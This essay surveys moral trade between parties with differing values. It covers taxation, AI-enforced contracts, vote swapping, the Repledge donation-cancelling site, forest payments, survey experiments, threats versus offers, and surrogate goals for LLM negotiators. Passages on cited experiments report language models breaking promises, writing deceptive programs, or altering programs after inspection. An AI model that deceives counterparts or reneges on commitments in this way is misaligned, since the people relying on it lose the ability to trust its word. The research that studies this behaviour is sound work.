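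The organiser could announce that the deal will include everyone who has ever cared about the good. Anyone who then altered their values would wreck the deal and gain nothing. But this works only if the organiser commits to it before anyone has changed, and people who foresee the announcement have a reason to change first. In the galaxy example, a person would gain only about a tenth of a percent by escaping the deal. Perhaps few people would alter their values for that, especially if they thought others might do the same and ruin the deal.

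### Taxation and its cost to minorities

A government avoids most of these problems by making everyone pay. In the galaxy example, the most an owner can gain by staying out is the value of her own galaxy, so an authority that can take the galaxy removes the temptation. Forethought therefore currently favours keeping one government, or a few, with the power to tax. It warns against a future of millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. Social pressure also gets people to pay, but Forethought doubts that it works in communities of more than a few thousand.

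Taxation can leave some people worse off than they would be without a deal. Suppose 100 people each own 1 unit of resources, and 60 of them want one shared good while the other 40 want a different one. Each person values a unit spent on her preferred shared good at 5 percent of a unit spent on herself, and does not care about the other good.

| Arrangement | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 |
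|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends privately | 1 | 1 |
| Each group funds its own good | 3 | 2 |
| The majority taxes everyone for its own good | 5 | 0 |

The majority does best by taxing everyone, but the minority then loses everything, so this is a transfer of resources rather than a moral trade. If the government let taxpayers choose which good to support, the result would be the one in the second row. But someone could then nominate a "shared" good that benefited only herself, so officials would have to decide which goods counted.

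The threat of a vote may also make voluntary schemes easier to agree on. Economists often assume that a person who vetoes a scheme can ensure that nobody gets the good. Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, supposes instead that if the scheme fails, people will hold a majority vote on whether to provide the good and split its cost equally. There may then be efficient schemes that everyone prefers to this fallback. Such a scheme is voluntary, but it depends on a government that could tax people if the scheme failed.

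### Could AI make contracts unbreakable?

The largest power holders have no government above them to enforce their deals. Reputation and sanctions are weak substitutes if breaking a deal would put one party beyond anyone's reach. Forethought imagines two powers that expect one of them to end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. They agree to take 5,000 each, but one later discovers that it could break the agreement and take everything.

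Suppose an enforcer has some chance of catching the cheat and leaving it with 1 unit. If the cheat's value grows with the logarithm of its resources, as in Forethought's example, a chance of about 7.5 percent is enough to deter it. If its value grows linearly, the chance has to be about 50 percent. Linear parties therefore need stronger enforcement, and the previous sections gave reasons to expect them to hold most resources in the long run.

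Forethought considers several ways to enforce a deal between two powers. The two could grow in step, so that neither could defeat the other in a single move and each could retaliate against small violations. Each would have to see the other's strength and care enough about future cooperation. Each could also put an AI system in charge of some of its own weapons or infrastructure, with instructions to punish its owner for breaking the deal. Or they could jointly build an AI-controlled force stronger than either of them. A human force of this kind would be an obvious target for capture, but Forethought thinks an AI force could in principle be tamper-proof and have motives that both sides could check.

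The hope that superintelligent AI will make contracts unbreakable therefore rests on several assumptions. The enforcer must have the goals the contract requires and keep them. Both parties must be able to verify this, and that neither has secretly built a second system. The enforcer must also be able to detect violations and have enough force to act on them. Greater intelligence helps with some of these requirements, but a more intelligent enforcer is no use to a party that cannot tell whether it favors the other side. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal between great powers would work, but is more hopeful than not.

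In experiments, current AI agents cooperate more when someone else supplies the enforcement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 without enforcement. The average was between 23 and 32 when they could see a new partner's past behaviour, 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70 with a mediator that could act for them, and 80 with contracts that made automatic payments. In theory, each of these arrangements can support full cooperation, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium.

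*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that promises worked less well without enforcement in a board game designed for pairs of identical models. Each player needed the other's coloured chips to cross some squares, and could promise to supply chips for the other's later moves. On average the models failed to keep 32 percent of these promises, though the rate ranged from 1 percent for one model to 94 percent for another. When a program carried out the terms automatically, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

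The form of the contract mattered too. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79 percent of the time with contracts in code and 61 percent with no contract. With contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, they finished only 46 percent of the time. The players seem to have relied too much on these agreements and stopped making the extra trades they needed. On boards where one player could finish alone, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but brought the stronger player no significant gain, so a strong power holder would want a better deal before signing.

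These experimenters built enforcement into the rules of the game, but rivals with no common authority would have to create it themselves. They might manage without an outside enforcer if they could read each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, though mutual defection is also stable.

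Letting parties read each other's programs creates its own risks. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that their opponents could read, and some of the strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that agents that can simulate one another may also find new ways to threaten one another. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists another weakness, which is that a party may be able to change its program after the inspection. So far, this research shows that AI agents can use commitments when they have them, but not that two hostile powers could trust the same machine.

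### The danger of binding forever

An enforcer that nobody can overrule would also enforce mistakes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people could write a constitution and give an AI both the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. This arrangement might outlast everyone who agreed to it. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

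Deals over distant resources can easily go wrong, because people may sell the resources before they understand their value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

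Forethought suggests several safeguards. A deal could expire after, say, 20 years, or include a clause that cancels it if a later AI model judges that it was unwise given what the parties knew at the time. The law could also forbid anyone to commit more than a tenth of their eventual claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

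Each safeguard also undermines part of the deal's purpose. If two powers know their agreement will expire in 20 years, they may spend those years racing for a better position in the next negotiation. Fearon's declining power attacks because it can't rely on promises about the future, and an expiry date would give it the same reason to attack. A cap seems less harmful. It limits the damage from a foolish trade, and parties that want to trade more can do so later, when they know more. But a cap would help little in an agreement to prevent a race, because such an agreement has to cover nearly everything the parties might race for.

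### Enforcement across galaxies

Distance makes all this harder. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent from the edge as radio signals, probably through many relay stations, would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. If the galaxies stayed within reach of one another for a trillion years, there would be time for about 10,000 round trips, though the expansion of space would reduce that number.

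Repeated dealing gives little protection when rounds are 110 million years apart. In the earlier example, honesty was the better choice only if a party expected at least half as much from the next round as from the present one. To meet that condition, the party can discount the future by no more than about six billionths a year, and this has to include the risk that its partner will no longer exist.

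Inspection is no easier. The congress could send inspectors to each galaxy, but Tomasik asks what would stop the locals from destroying them. The congress could require the locals to prove at its next session that they had left the inspectors alone, but he doubts anyone could verify the proof. Even if the congress discovered a violation, its police would arrive millions of years late.

Tomasik therefore prefers to settle the terms before anyone leaves. The factions could divide the universe into regions. Or they could agree on a single compromise design for every probe, so that no faction could gain by seizing more than its share of galaxies. Either plan requires the settlers' descendants, human or digital, to keep the same goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very hard. Descendants in galaxies that are out of contact might develop different values and eventually fight.

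His other proposal is to mix the factions in every galaxy, so that each has allies there to hold the others to their agreements. Most bargaining could then be local. But one faction might wipe out the others in some galaxy, and the rest of the supercluster might never find out or be able to remedy it.

Mixing also conflicts with trades that give each party a different region. If both must keep forces everywhere, each spends resources watching over places it has traded away. Mixing, or sending the same design everywhere, suits a shared good or a hybrid much better, because every faction then has something to protect in every region.

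Trading within a single galaxy would avoid many of these delays. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a congress there could complete a round in about 100,000 years. Tomasik estimates that the galaxy has 100 to 400 billion stars, compared with about 200 trillion in the supercluster. Such bargains could still involve enormous resources, though a party that values resources linearly would regret leaving out the rest.

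### Would the same enforcers prevent the loss?

An authority that could make rivals honour a trade in galaxies could presumably also forbid them to race for those galaxies. Moral trade would then work mainly where competition destroyed little, and the worst losses would occur where nobody could rely on a promise. This is the most serious problem with the idea that trade will compensate for competition.

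Consider again the two rivals with 100 units each. Racing destroys a fifth of what each has, and trading multiplies what each has by 1.5. Suppose there is an even chance that reliable enforcement will exist. With it, they trade without racing and each gets 150. Without it, they race, can't trade and each gets 80. The average of 115 is more than 100, but trade doesn't make up for a loss in either case, because they trade only if they don't race.

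Now suppose that racing and trading are independent of each other, and each still has an even chance of happening. The average falls slightly, to 112.5, but in a quarter of cases the rivals race first, trade afterwards and end up with 120. So a party that was counting on trade to make up for a destructive race has reason to mind if peace and trade depend on the same enforcement, though a party that cares only about its average result does not.

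Peace and trade do not always need the same enforcement. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty and used satellites and inspectors to check compliance. Counting missiles is far easier than confirming that the people of a distant society are as happy or wise as promised. Secure property rights could also stop a million owners from fighting over one another's galaxies without requiring any of them to fund consensium. In such cases, competition destroys little because there is peace, but trade is too limited to make up for much of what is lost.

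Trade can also be possible where a peace treaty is not. Rivals can swap planets for stars a few at a time, so that neither has much to gain by cheating, whereas one decisive attack may end a peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, many small exchanges between them and humans would make peace worth far more to both sides than war. This would help mainly by preventing conflict, and it relies on courts that both sides obey.

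Compensation is more plausible if enforcement arrives late. Rivals might arm or race for decades before anyone builds an enforcer they all trust, and then trade with what they have left. This can work only if no side has won by then. If one side has already taken everything, or can do so whenever it likes, the other has nothing to offer and no way to insist on a contract.

Enforcement could also work in settled regions but fail at the frontier. An authority at home could still punish a party for what its probes did, if the party had property there to lose. The authority would have less power over settlers who had cut their ties with home, and it could do nothing about probes that had left before it existed and were too fast to catch.

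## Do people with opposed values trade when they can?

People have already tried moral trade on a small scale, relying only on ordinary promises and laws. The most familiar examples are in legislatures. Ord describes a senator who holds the balance of power and votes for several of the government's main bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. Legislators can easily spot a cheat because they vote in public, and can punish her later because they will need one another again. Ordinary voters and donors have neither public votes nor repeated dealings to help them enforce a trade.

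### Swapping votes

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush and Al Gore were almost tied in the polls. Ralph Nader of the Green Party hoped to win 5 percent of the national vote, which would have qualified his party for federal funding at the next election. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first, so an extra vote for Gore in Massachusetts, a safe state, would not help him, while a vote for Nader in Florida might help Bush win.

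Two websites, voteswap2000.com and votexchange2000.com, put such voters in touch by email. A Nader supporter in Florida would promise to vote for Gore, and a Gore supporter in Massachusetts would promise to vote for Nader. Nader's national total stayed the same, and Gore gained a vote in Florida, where it could affect the result.

*Porter v. Bowen* (Fisher 2007), the appeals court ruling on vote-swapping sites, reports that voteswap2000.com matched 5,041 people. Nobody knows how many kept their promises, because the ballot is secret. A user could lie about where she lived, promise the same vote to several people, or vote as she had intended all along. The site warned users that they were taking one another's word.

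Four days after voteswap2000.com opened, California's chief elections officer threatened its owners with prosecution. They shut down the matching system at once, and the owners of the other site soon did the same. Officials in Oregon and Minnesota also considered vote swapping illegal, while those in Maine, Michigan and Nebraska did not. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that California's threat had violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that vote swapping, unlike vote selling, brings no private profit, only a slightly better chance of the election result the swappers want. The state had a real interest in preventing fraud, but it had no evidence of any and had not shown that milder measures, such as checking users' identities, would fail.

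People who traded votes in 2000 hoped that Bush would lose and Nader would reach 5 percent, but Bush won and Nader fell well short. Vote-trading sites attracted thousands of offers in 2000 and 2004, but the two that Ord names, Nader Trader and VotePair, had closed by 2015.

These swaps show that strangers will make a moral trade on trust. They are weaker evidence about opponents, because both parties to a swap preferred Gore to Bush. Opponents do sometimes trade, too. Tomasik has heard of couples who agree that neither will vote, since their votes would cancel out.

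### Repledge

A company called Repledge tried to arrange trades between real opponents by letting donors cancel opposing political gifts and send the money to charity. Eric Zolt, a tax law professor in Los Angeles, founded it with two colleagues. The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign money, gives an example in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). Members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to her opponent. The site matches $700 from each side and sends the $1,400 to charities the members have chosen. The first candidate gets the remaining $300 and her opponent gets nothing, so the gap between them is still $300, as it would have been without the site.

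Members did not have to trust one another to pay, because a payment processor would put a hold on each pledge and nobody could withdraw one afterwards. If one side pledged more than the other, the site would match the same share of every pledge on the larger side. For example, if 40 percent of the money pledged to a candidate was matched, 40 percent of each supporter's pledge would go to charity.

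Repledge had a working demonstration by April 2012, when Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) tried it with a hypothetical dollar. It then needed four FEC commissioners to agree on an opinion about whether it was legal. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) of its meeting that May records two ties. Three commissioners voted for a draft that would have allowed the site and against a different draft, and the other three did the reverse. The FEC approved the plan in November 2015 for the 2016 election. It reasoned that a pledge was only a conditional promise, and that Repledge would process payments for donors on the same terms for both candidates.

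The site still never opened. Pelc attributes this to a lack of money. Its founder estimated that running it in 2012 would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to take card payments. But in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, Eric Neyman reports that two of the founders told him the main obstacle was legal. The political parties would probably sue because the site would take their money, and Zolt thought the FEC's ruling could be interpreted in several ways. He estimated that a new version would cost about $250,000.

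Either sum is tiny compared with the $2.75 billion that Pelc says the two parties raised for the 2024 election. But the site would have benefited thousands of donors, each with little at stake, at the expense of two well-funded organisations. Even if a deal left both candidates' chances unchanged, their campaigns would have less to spend on staff and advertising. Power holders who tried to trade instead of fight could face the same resistance from their generals and arms makers.

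While planning a successor to Repledge, Neyman noticed another weakness. A donor who cares only about charity could pretend to be a Democrat. If the site matched her $100 with a Republican's, charity would get $200 instead of the $100 she could have given directly. The Republican would have given up $100 of support for his candidate to cancel a gift that the Democrats would never have received. Neyman's remedy is to send only half of the matched money to charity, so that the donor's $100 raises no more for charity than giving it directly. This removes her reason to lie, but it also halves the gain from honest trades.

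Holding donors' money doesn't guarantee that they are honest about their other donations either. A political fundraiser who replied to Neyman pointed out that committed partisans can give to many other groups on their side. A donor could cancel $100 through the site and then send another $100 to one of those groups.

### Paying for forests

Deals between governments and large organisations have lasted longer. In the first debt-for-nature swap, in 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. Lenders who doubt a country will repay them sell its debt for less than its face value, so a charity can cancel a large debt for a smaller sum. In exchange, the country gives up some use of its land. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since the first.

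Through the Amazon Fund, Norway and other donors make direct payments to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Pelc describes the money as compensating farmers who would otherwise have turned forest into farmland. Norway's payments depend on results, which limits its losses if Brazil does not deliver. Even so, the arrangement broke down in 2019 after Brazil's government changed, although Norway valued the forest as much as before. President Jair Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and Norway and Germany suspended their payments. The fund resumed work only in 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had returned to the presidency.

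It is not clear how much of this is moral trade. Pelc argues that Norwegians and Brazilians both value the rainforest for moral reasons, but that Brazil, being poorer, gives more weight to development. If wealth is the only difference between them, the deal does not depend on different moral views, so it falls outside Ord's definition. The reason to trade would then disappear if the countries became equally rich. If they would still disagree at that point about how much the forest matters, they could keep trading.

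Pelc finds a larger example in modern trade agreements, in which rich countries offer access to their markets in return for better labour and environmental standards abroad. Critics see these clauses as a way to protect rich countries' industries from cheaper competitors. Pelc thinks that at least some reflect real moral concern, and that this concern grows with wealth, because people who have plenty of cheap goods care less about getting more. If that is right, greater wealth would end some moral trades and make others possible.

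### What people say they would do

Pelc ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans in 2024 to find out whether opponents object to trading at all. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to their own side, either in party politics or in the dispute over abortion, and that someone else was about to give $100 to the other side. A mutual friend suggested that both give to charity instead. Each respondent had chosen the charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental group. Pelc picked these causes because Americans' views on them have little to do with party.

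Of those offered the party deal, 86 percent accepted. For abortion, the figure was 73 percent.

Before seeing the offer, some respondents read a short description of logrolling, the practice of trading votes in Congress, and the others read about how a bill becomes law. The logrolling text made people significantly less willing to trade, although Pelc had expected it to make moral trade seem normal. Perhaps it brought out a hidden unease about bargaining over principles, or people's dislike of such deals among politicians carried over. The drop appeared among people who judge actions mainly by duties and rules. Pelc found no drop among those who judge mainly by results, but there were too few of them to rule out an equally large one.

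Pelc designed the second experiment to make refusal more likely. It ran from 1 to 4 November, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 respondents, all Democrats or Republicans. The shared cause was the conservation of public parks, whether or not respondents cared about it. The opponent, Alex, was either a moderate or a "strongly committed" supporter of the other party. This time 83 percent of respondents accepted, including 88 percent of moderates and 78 percent of strong partisans. Alex's own commitment made almost no difference.

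Pelc's model of the deal suggests why strong partisans might hold back. Suppose each dollar to a donor's own party is worth γ to her, each dollar to the other party costs her γ, and each dollar to the parks is worth α. If both people give $100 to their parties, the gifts cancel and she gets 0. If both keep the deal, she gets 200α, however partisan she is. But if she gives to the parks and her opponent cheats, she gets 100α − 100γ. So if she thinks he will keep his word with probability *p*, she should accept when

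200α*p* + (100α − 100γ)(1 − *p*) > 0, or γ/α < (1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*).

A donor who values a dollar to her party twice as much as a dollar to the parks should accept the trade if she thinks the other donor is more than one-third likely to keep his word. If she values it ten times as much, she needs to be about 82 percent sure. In this model, the strength of her views affects her decision only because the other side may cheat, so both strong partisans and moderates should accept a deal that nobody could break.

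Pelc explains the result differently, suggesting that strong partisans expect to give up more than a typical opponent does. Pelc also expected the deal to be more attractive when the opponent was more committed, and suggests that a reluctance to deal with committed opponents cancelled this out. But in the model, the donor's payoff does not depend on how much her opponent cares, so the opponent's commitment may not have made the deal more attractive in the first place.

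In the first experiment, Pelc asked everyone, including those who had accepted, for the main reason they might think twice.

| Main concern | Party deal | Abortion deal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
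| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the commonest worry on both issues. But on abortion, the two objections of principle together outnumbered it, by 29 percent to 23.

The second experiment also tested whether a trade makes opponents like each other more. Some respondents first learned that Alex had agreed to the deal, then said whether the other party had any valid points and whether they would do a paid task with someone like Alex. They were slightly warmer than the others, but not significantly so. Pelc is more hopeful in the abstract for another version of the paper, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, saying that trading may itself reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant.

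Nobody in these surveys gave up any money. Pelc also supplied the opponent, the terms and the charity, all of which real traders would have to find for themselves. The results suggest that most people do not think moral trade is wrong in itself, but they do not show how many would sign up for it. Repledge never got far enough to provide that evidence.

### Sacred values and fewer things to trade

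Some people hold sacred values, which they will not exchange for money or other ordinary goods. Pelc discusses research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people who faced such a trade-off reaffirmed the value more strongly. Tomasik says such values arise in disputes over abortion, holy land and Iran's nuclear programme. People may still give up one sacred value for another, so he thinks bargains are possible if the parties don't insist on a single currency.

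American law similarly forbids people to sell a vote for money but, since *Porter v. Bowen*, protects their right to exchange it for another vote. Pelc's deals also paid no one to give up a cause, since all the money went to charity. This may partly explain why so many people accepted them. Even so, three times as many people worried about betraying their beliefs in deals about abortion as in deals about party politics.

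Ord suggests that a special currency that people could spend only on moral services might ease the discomfort of putting a price on something sacred. Without a currency, each side has to find something that it can bear to give up and that the other side holds sacred.

Political polarisation makes moral trade harder. Pelc imagines a vegetarian who doesn't mind what software she uses and a campaigner for open-source software who doesn't mind what he eats. Each can do what the other wants with little sacrifice. If everyone in a society had one such cause and was indifferent to all the others, frictionless trade could satisfy people as fully as if they all shared the same cause. But as people sort themselves into two political camps, their views on religion, climate and vaccination line up with their party, so fewer issues matter a lot to one side and little to the other. Opponents can still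 cancel their spending and fund something neutral instead, but only while they agree on what is neutral. The 83 percent who accepted public parks suggest that Americans still agreed on some neutral causes in 2024.

Power holders who disagreed about everything would have the same difficulty, and would also have a reason to try to convert each other. Pelc points out that someone who likes blueberries benefits when others prefer raspberries, but someone with a moral cause would rather have everyone share it than trade for their help.

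### Which obstacles would remain?

Several things that prevent moral trade today would matter less to power holders. A donor with $100 has little reason to spend an afternoon looking for an opponent to trade with, and nobody has earned enough from such donors to pay for lawyers. Parties dividing galaxies would have far more to gain and ample resources to negotiate.

Better advice should also reduce overconfidence. Tomasik suggests that each side may overestimate how much its own spending achieves, or at least want to appear confident. But only about one in eight of Pelc's respondents said their main concern was that their side was more effective. As an earlier section showed, even extreme confidence need not rule out a deal if the donor values the shared charity enough.

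It is harder to judge from the record how much distrust prevents trade. Distrust was the most common worry in Pelc's first survey, yet thousands of people signed up to swap votes with strangers whose ballots they could not check. Repledge planned to put a hold on every pledge so that donors would not have to trust one another to pay, but the site never opened. Distrust would matter more among power holders, because they might lose everything if a partner cheated, rather than the single vote a voter risks in a swap.

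Sacred values could keep people from trading however rich and well advised they are. A person who thinks it wrong to sell a holy place has not made a mistake that an adviser could correct, and the richer she is, the less she needs the money. Advisers might find something else sacred that she would accept in exchange, but only if the other side has it to offer.

Loyalty may be just as lasting. Tomasik passes on a suggestion that people sometimes make political donations to show which side they are on rather than to change policy. Such a donor gains nothing by cancelling her gift, and her friends may think less of her for dealing with the other side. Pelc's surveys would tend to miss this motive, because respondents answered without their friends watching. A power holder who depends on loyal supporters might turn down a good bargain for the same reason, while one who answers to nobody would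 be freer to accept it.

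## When does bargaining make the world worse?

When Victoria offers to give to the poor if Paul stops eating meat, he gains an option and can safely ignore it. Other proposals make the recipient wish the proposer had never appeared.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An offer proposes to make someone better off if they agree, and a threat proposes to make them worse off if they don't. Telling them apart therefore requires a baseline for "better" and "worse". Kiener's *Coercion* describes two baselines that the philosopher Robert Nozick considered: what would normally happen, and what morality requires. They give different results in Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

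Neither baseline suits moral trade. If the baseline is the normal course of events, anyone can turn a threat into an offer by doing the harm regularly. This baseline also classes some ordinary offers as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The moral baseline fails because the parties to a moral trade often disagree about what morality requires. Someone who thinks animals don't matter will see her promise to stop hurting them as a favour, while an animal welfarist will see it as her duty.

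Nozick later used a third comparison, between how someone fares after an exchange and how they would have fared if the other party did not exist. A customer who buys apples is better off than she would be without the greengrocer, but a man who pays a blackmailer $10,000 to keep a secret is worse off than he would be without the blackmailer. Wysocki (2024) examines this comparison in detail in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*.

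On its own, this test wrongly counts some deals as threats. If Paul did not exist, nobody would eat his share of meat, and Victoria could keep her money. Rivals who agree to divide the galaxies instead of racing for them would each prefer to have no rival. Nozick therefore added a second condition, that the payment buys relief only from something that "would not threaten if not for the possibility of an exchange". Paul eats meat because it is convenient, and the rival wants the galaxies for herself, so both would do the same if deals were impossible. A blackmailer with no other reason to reveal the secret would not reveal it. Here, a proposal counts as a threat if it meets both conditions.

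### Alice and Bob

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would spend on things he considers worthless.

Suppose Bob has 100 units, Alice demands 30, and the mistreatment would cost her 5 units and do 50 units of harm by Bob's values. Bob is left with 70 if he pays, and 50 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Paying is his better choice once she has made the threat, but he would have had 100 if Alice had never existed.

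After a refusal, Alice has nothing to gain from spending 5 units on cruelty, so Bob may not believe her unless she binds herself in advance. The unbreakable contracts that would make large moral trades possible could also make threats like this one credible. If Bob will pay with probability *p*, a binding threat brings her an average of

30*p* − 5(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is more than one seventh. It could therefore pay Alice to threaten people who refuse six times out of seven, even though she would have to carry out most of her threats. The cheaper the harm is to inflict, the more refusals she can afford.

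Threats can also lead to disaster when both sides commit to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each program a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. If each AI takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

### Why a few threats could outweigh the gains from trade

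Suppose that a world without bargaining is worth 1 by some view. Bargaining multiplies the value of well-used resources by *g*, but a fraction *f* of all resources goes into carrying out threats. Each unit spent that way does *w* times as much harm as a unit would have done good without trade. The world is then worth

*g*(1 − *f*) − *wf*,

and bargaining has made it worse overall if

*f* > (*g* − 1)/(*g* + *w*).

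With a gain multiplier of 1.5 and harms that weigh the same as goods, threats would have to use up more than 20 percent of all resources to outweigh the gains. If harms weigh 100 times as much as goods (*w* = 100), about half of one percent would be enough. At 1 percent, the world would be worth about 0.49, roughly half its value without bargaining. Larger gains are harder to cancel. If trade multiplied value a thousandfold, as it does for the million galaxy owners who agree to fund consensium, threats would have to use up about nine tenths of all resources, even with *w* at 100.

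Forethought gives several reasons why *w* might be high. Some moral views hold that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Even if those views are wrong, terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than comparably wonderful ones. Threateners would also look for whatever hurt their victims most for the resources used, so the harms they chose would not be typical.

The damage also depends on how a view adds up good and bad things. A satiable view may cap the net total after subtracting the bads from the goods, or it may cap the value of the goods first and then subtract the bads. Suppose the world has 10,000 units of resources, of which 9,900 each produce 1 unit of good and the other 100 go into carrying out threats, and that the satiable views have a cap of 50.

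| Upper limit | How goods and bads combine | Harm per unit spent on threats | Value of this world | Forethought's verdict on a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Jointly | 1 | 50 | Likely |
| 50 | Jointly | 200 | −10,100 | Unlikely |
| 50, with a lower limit of −50 | Separately | 1 | 0 | Unlikely; zero at best |
| 50, with no lower limit | Separately | 1 | −50 | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing |
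| None | By simple addition | 1 | 9,800 | Uncertain |
| None | By simple addition | 200 | −10,100 | Unlikely |

A mostly great future here means one that achieves most of the value it could have had. In the first row, the world contains so much good that subtracting 100 units of bad still leaves the total far above the limit. In the third and fourth rows, the same 100 units ruin the future, because the value of goods has already reached its limit and more goods add nothing. Someone with such a view might have been content with one flourishing galaxy, but cannot be compensated for cruelty in another.

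The second row depends on how heavily the bads weigh. If the harm were 98 per unit instead of 200, the net total would still be above 50 and the view would be fully satisfied. In the fifth row, the figure of 9,800 assumes that everyone else uses their resources in the way this view favors. Forethought's uncertainty about that row comes mainly from its doubt that there will be good hybrids for linear values, which is a problem even without threats. If society could prevent threats altogether, Forethought expects that the future would be mostly great on all but linear views.

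These verdicts assume that carrying out threats takes a small but meaningful share of resources, and nobody has a good estimate of that share. Forethought says that it has not studied the matter closely, and that other researchers hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely. It still concludes that preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, because so many views are vulnerable to them. Threats would do damage even if they always succeeded and never had to be carried out, because people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

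### Refusing to give in

If Alice knew that Bob would never give in, she would have no reason to threaten him. Bob could commit to refusing, but he would suffer the full harm whenever someone failed to notice his commitment, did not believe it, or had already made a binding threat.

Suppose Bob has a policy of refusing to give in to threats, and there is a probability *q* that Alice threatens him anyway and carries out the threat. Refusing loses him 50*q* on average and giving in loses him 30, so he should refuse if *q* is below 60 percent. If he regarded the mistreatment as 3,000 units of harm instead of 50, and giving in still lost him 30, he should refuse only if *q* was below 1 percent. The people who care most about preventing terrible things therefore risk the most by refusing.

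A policy of refusing to give in to threats may also provoke retaliation. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that such a policy deprives extortionists of income, so they may want to discourage others by punishing anyone who adopts it. Baumann still allows that a firm commitment never to give in might prove valuable.

A party that refuses threats also has to recognise them, which Baumann considers quite difficult. If Bob treats every unwelcome proposal as a threat, he will turn down some good trades. If he makes exceptions for people who would have done the harm anyway, Alice has a reason to look like one of them.

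### Outlawing threats

A law could punish Alice for making the threat, so that Bob would not have to hold out alone. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence, but threats to do something legal are harder to deal with. Telling the truth about someone is usually legal, and so is asking them for money, but threatening to tell the truth unless they pay can be blackmail.

Nozick wanted to prohibit exchanges that meet both of his conditions. Wysocki thinks this fits badly with Nozick's own libertarian principles and would ban only fraud. Whichever is right, a court applying the second condition would have to decide what the proposer would have done if nobody could pay. If Alice bought a cruel but profitable farm and offered to close it for a fee, she might seem no different from any other farmer, even if she had bought it to get Bob to pay.

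Rivals with no common government would also have to agree on a law against such threats, and Forethought finds it far from obvious that any system that reliably prevented them would be stable and acceptable to all the rivals. A party that cares only about its own galaxy is hard to threaten from a distance and may gain from threatening others, so it would have little reason to sign without compensation. But demanding compensation for giving up extortion is itself much like extortion.

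### Surrogate goals

Another defence is to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. Baumann suggests that a party could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it did not care about before. For example, it could come to care intensely that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere. If the party refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, the result would be a harmless metal sphere.

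The party would still lose resources whenever it gave in to a threat. Baumann thinks the surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as they already were. If it made threats less profitable, extortionists might punish the party for adopting it, and if it made them more profitable, extortionists would make more threats.

People would find it hard to acquire such a goal deliberately, but developers might be able to give one to an AI system that negotiates for them. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, using language models that are now several generations old. In one scenario, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. The surrogate version of the threat is to burn $100 instead. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat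 exactly as often as it would have given in to the first.

Simply telling the models to do this worked poorly across the 101 scenarios. Two other methods worked much better. One was to train the model on its own responses to ordinary threats. The other split the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the situation contains a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary one that it replaces.
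3. In a fresh conversation, it decides how to respond to the rewritten threat.

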